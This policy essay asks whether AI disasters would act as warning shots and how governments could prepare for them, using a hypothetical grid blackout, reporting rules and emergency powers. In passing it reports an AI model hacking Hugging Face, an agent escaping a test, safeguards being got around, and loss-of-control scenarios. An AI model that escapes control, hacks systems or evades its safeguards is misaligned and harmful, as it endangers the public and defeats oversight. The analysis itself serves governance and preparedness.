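Another objection is that people will notice a disaster but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster humanity survives will probably come from weaker AI. If a terrorist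 used weaker AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

The supplement also argues that AI companies probably couldn't learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to a cause like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

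Some reactions to the Hugging Face breach fit this prediction. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders needed models with fewer restrictions, because American models had refused to help analyse the attack and the company had turned to a Chinese one. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, its chief executive was in Washington to argue for the fast release of the model that had done the hacking.

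A response to the wrong danger can still build useful capacity. Congress required approval of new drugs because of a poisonous solvent, and the FDA later used that requirement to keep thalidomide off the market. An agency founded to stop AI hacking could hire people who later test for loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement allows that politicians might use a minor disaster to ban superintelligence. It compares this to the American invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks of 11 September 2001 but which some officials already wanted.

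*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats Covid-19 as a practice run that governments failed. Some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people do this work, it is often publicly funded, and no large industry depends on it, so banning it after a pandemic that killed millions should have been fairly easy. Governments did not ban it. Soares concludes that they are even less likely to restrain AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it and poses a danger that is harder to picture.

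Commenters replied that Covid-19 is only one case. Governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, began tracking asteroids and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, all without waiting for a catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that campaigners normally expect a significant law to take six to ten years, and Soares was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. By August 2025 the American government seemed inclined to stop funding the riskiest virus research, though few other countries had joined it. Covid-19 was also not a clear warning, since the origin of the virus is still disputed.

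In 2026 some advocates of stopping AI development argued that pandemics and plane crashes were the wrong comparison for AI. They said politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not obviously at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understood the danger they might treat it like a threat of war, without needing a disaster to convince them. The advocates preferred to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before the first explosion. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because governments recognised the danger and still built the bombs, partly for fear that an enemy would do so first, and the post-war plans for international control failed.

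### A long blackout

Two lists of conditions make these arguments easier to apply. Researchers who want to halt frontier AI development have proposed eight tests for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. A separate comparison of past disasters proposes five conditions for an international agreement.

Suppose that in January an unknown group uses AI agents to attack electricity companies in the United States and Canada. The group has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run on their own computers, and removed its safeguards. Thirty million people lose power, some for eleven days. Several hundred die from the cold or because their medical equipment fails.

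| Test | What it asks | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could this plausibly happen? | Pass: hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, without modern AI |
| Timely | Would there still be time to prevent something worse? | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Would it make a strong impression? | Pass |
| Sudden | Would people experience it as a single moment? | Pass |
| Unexpected | Would it contradict what people believed? | Uncertain: experts have predicted such attacks for years |
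| Attribution | Would people see AI as the cause? | Uncertain: they might blame the attackers, the power companies or China |
| Backlash | Would people turn against AI development? | Probably fail: power companies would want better AI to defend themselves |
| Response | Is a suitable policy ready, with people to promote it? | Partly: several bills exist, but a "kill switch" can't reach a downloaded model |

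The blackout would almost certainly produce a strong response, but not necessarily one that slowed frontier AI. Congress would probably spend more on protecting the grid and rebuild the cybersecurity agency that lost a third of its staff in 2025. This would count as a failure under the eight tests, which are meant to identify events that would restrain superintelligence development, but it would still increase the government's capacity to deal with AI-enabled attacks. The tests are also only a reasoned checklist. The researchers used them to grade possible future events and did not check whether the tests could predict the results of past ones.

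The five conditions for an international agreement are a trusted institution with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident met all five. Radioactive material spread across Europe, and governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. After Covid-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and has not been joined by the United States.

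The conditions are drawn from a handful of famous cases, so they may describe those cases better than they predict the next one. For the blackout, they suggest an agreement between the United States and Canada to protect the grid. A global treaty on AI looks unlikely, because no AI body has the standing of the atomic agency and the model's Chinese origin would probably make Washington suspicious.

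Suppose instead that an American company's agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and then caused the same blackout. The company's records would identify the cause, voters would know whom to blame, and a bill that let the government shut down the company's models would address the problem. A law controlling frontier AI would be much more likely, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

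### How AI differs from earlier hazards

Most of the evidence on crises comes from medicines, aircraft, banks and epidemics. AI differs from these in several ways, most of which would make it harder for a government to come out of a shock with more capacity to govern.

A few companies hold the information a government would need. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) finds that for most types of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it causes harm, and the developer has the least reason to report it. Developers can also miss the danger. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, and Axios cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had failed to notice an attack lasting days. New legal authority would be less useful to officials who can't see what they are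 regulating. The evidence that companies hold the information is strong, but it is less clear how they would behave after a disaster. They might share much more than usual, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island.

Low pay also makes it hard for the government to hire AI experts. Most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. A disaster might make the shortage worse, because companies would need the same people to repair their systems. The evidence is indirect. Britain's safety inspectorate and the American offshore drilling regulator both had trouble matching private salaries, but thousands of scientists worked on military problems in the Second World War because they thought the cause mattered. A frightening enough AI disaster could lead people to work for the government for the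 same reason, at least for a few years.

Rivalry with China pushes governments to move quickly on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, while China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. There is plenty of evidence that American leaders use competition with China as an argument against regulation, but it is harder to predict what they would do after a disaster. Sputnik led the United States to spend more on science and rockets. An AI attack from abroad could prompt similar spending, which would give the state more expertise without making it more inclined to restrain the technology.

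China may be better prepared for an emergency than this rivalry suggests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a national law already divides emergency work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and assigns responsibilities for it. In 2025, a Chinese standards committee also added preventing loss of control to its AI safety principles. China would already have a chain of command in an AI disaster, though this doesn't show that the system would cope.

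Disagreement about the cause of a disaster tends to block reform, and the cause of an AI disaster can be hard to establish. A company may have records of what attackers asked a model on its servers to do, but if they run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators may find little to connect the model to the attack. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for escalating incidents on an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The plot did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

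Rules about AI can become obsolete quickly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scheme for classifying incidents by technology would now put most of them under "other" if it had been designed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A law that described the blackout's technology in detail might be out of date before its regulator had hired staff. Legislators could grant broad powers and let the regulator fill in the details, but American courts have become less willing to accept this. So the speed of change probably reduces the value of new legal authority. Regulation can still be useful, though, since aviation and drug regulators have coped with decades of new technology by revising their rules under existing laws.

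Finally, an AI shock could disable the government's own systems just when it needed them. Hurricane Katrina cut communications along the Gulf coast, but officials in Washington could still work. In the Mexican attacks, hackers gained administrative control of the infrastructure that runs Jalisco state's computer systems. During the blackout, the agencies meant to find the attackers might have no electricity and not know which of their own computers to trust. Losing these systems would strongly favor erosion of the state's capacity, because it would affect every other part of the response. There is good evidence that government systems are vulnerable, but not that an attack could disable a rich country's government for long.

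### More control without better oversight

An AI disaster could leave a government with far more control over the technology but no better understanding of what is safe. If AI caused a blackout, for example, a president might take over data centres, restrict open-weight models and order companies to give their best systems to the armed forces. Most of these measures would increase what Mann calls despotic power. They would improve oversight only if officials could judge when to use the new powers and somebody outside the executive could check how they used them.

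The Trump administration has already used one power in this way. Kahn and Forlini report that in June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, so the order may have made the public safer. But Congress wrote the export laws mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Those laws contain no standard for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, and a president could use the same power against a company for reasons other than safety.

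Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, expects governments to respond to AI hacking by restricting open-weight models. He told Fortune that they would then have to protect the organisations that had relied on those models, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them." The state would have to run a large new service, probably with AI from the companies it was supposed to regulate. A government that depended on a company's model to keep essential services running would find it hard to order the company to shut that model down.

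If the government took over the companies' work entirely, it would be judging its own products. Japan's economy ministry had a similar conflict before Fukushima, when it both promoted nuclear power and oversaw its safety. Secrecy would make the government's conflict worse, because outsiders could not tell whether officials had tested a military system properly or approved it because they wanted it quickly.

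Some concentration of control is useful in an emergency. The Federal Aviation Agency made flying safer by taking over jobs that several bodies had shared, and an attack on the grid would do more damage if each department thought another was in charge. But Congress left accident investigation to a separate board, so the aviation agency did not investigate its own failures. Congress could divide the work on AI in the same way.

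### What governments could prepare

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis without predicting which crisis would come. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and seizures of power. They then assessed 13 of a planned 65 capabilities, asking whether each would help, whether anything could replace it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

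Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, none of them replaceable, so a government that had built only half might be little better off than one that had built none. Cyberattacks and biological weapons looked more manageable because existing agencies could do part of the work. These are the opinions of a small team, with no more than two ratings of each capability, and the team considers the results tentative.

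The least demanding recommendation is for governments to name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check beforehand whether officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied governments. In the pilot, this kind of coordination helped in more scenarios than almost any other capability, but it seldom decided the outcome. The ability to stop people from using a dangerous system was decisive in about a third of scenarios, more than any other capability. It requires legal authority and technical access as well as good contacts.

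#### Thresholds and reporting

A lead agency can act only if it hears about a danger in time, and many current reporting duties begin after somebody has been hurt. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's provision on stolen frontier models treats a theft as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. New York uses the same definition. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

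Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger an alert before they cause harm, including the theft of a model, a developer's loss of control over one, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They take the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. They would also group small incidents with the same cause, as European financial regulators require for computer failures at banks. When they applied their eight criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five to international attention, marked two for a lower level of alert and discarded three. The sample is small, and other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

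Suppose the group behind the blackout had entered one power company's control system six months earlier and left without doing any damage. The EU's rule on critical infrastructure would not have required a report, because nothing was disrupted. The developer of the open-weight model would not have known about the intrusion. Only the power company could have reported it, so a useful system would need reports from victims as well as developers. Airlines and regulators learn from near misses partly because international rules separate investigation from blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

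Additional reports would be useful only if someone had time to read them. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing rules also don't cover models that companies use only internally. OpenAI was using one of the two models in the July breach this way.

#### Draft laws and treaties

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis that set limits on the most dangerous uses of AI and are divided into parts that could be adopted quickly. Negotiators could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until a crisis made governments readier to settle them. Chatham House, the think tank that published their paper, adds that some existing bodies could act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Chesterman and Hall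 (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, go further, calling for an international AI agency now. The speed with which governments agreed the Chernobyl conventions supports their proposal, but the United States and China have shown little interest in giving such an agency real power.

The history of crisis laws is a good reason to keep drafts ready, but a draft may not fit the disaster that arrives. If Congress had only a "kill switch" bill ready after the blackout, it might pass that bill and do nothing about open-weight models or badly protected power stations. Drafters could reduce this risk by writing several short bills for different causes and testing each against hypothetical disasters, much as Mengesha and colleagues test capabilities.

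#### Reserve staff

A government could shorten the wait for trained experts by keeping a reserve. It could recruit university researchers, retired engineers and specialists from other industries in advance, give them security clearances and practise with them every year. Paying 200 people $2,000 a day for ten days a year would cost $4 million, two-fifths of the current budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Wartime research in the United States worked partly because Vannevar Bush's office already knew which laboratories had the right people.

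Many of the best candidates for a reserve work for AI companies, which would need them in the same emergency and might be under investigation. A reserve could therefore support permanent staff but not replace them. Someone inside the government would still have to choose the tests and recognise a bad answer.

#### Powers that expire

Officials will probably need some emergency powers that would be dangerous to leave in place. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest defining beforehand what would trigger these powers and holding officials democratically accountable for how they use them. Congress could, for instance, let a regulator take a model offline for 30 days if it had evidence of an imminent attack, and require a court to approve any extension. The power itself could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

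An expiry date alone may not be enough to limit an emergency power. Congress kept renewing section 215 of the PATRIOT Act while its main use was secret, so legislators would need a public account of each shutdown, and of the evidence for it, before they voted. Inspections, testing laboratories and reporting duties should not end on the same date as the power. If they did, AI companies could wait for public attention to fade and then lobby against renewal, and the government would lose its trained staff along with the power.
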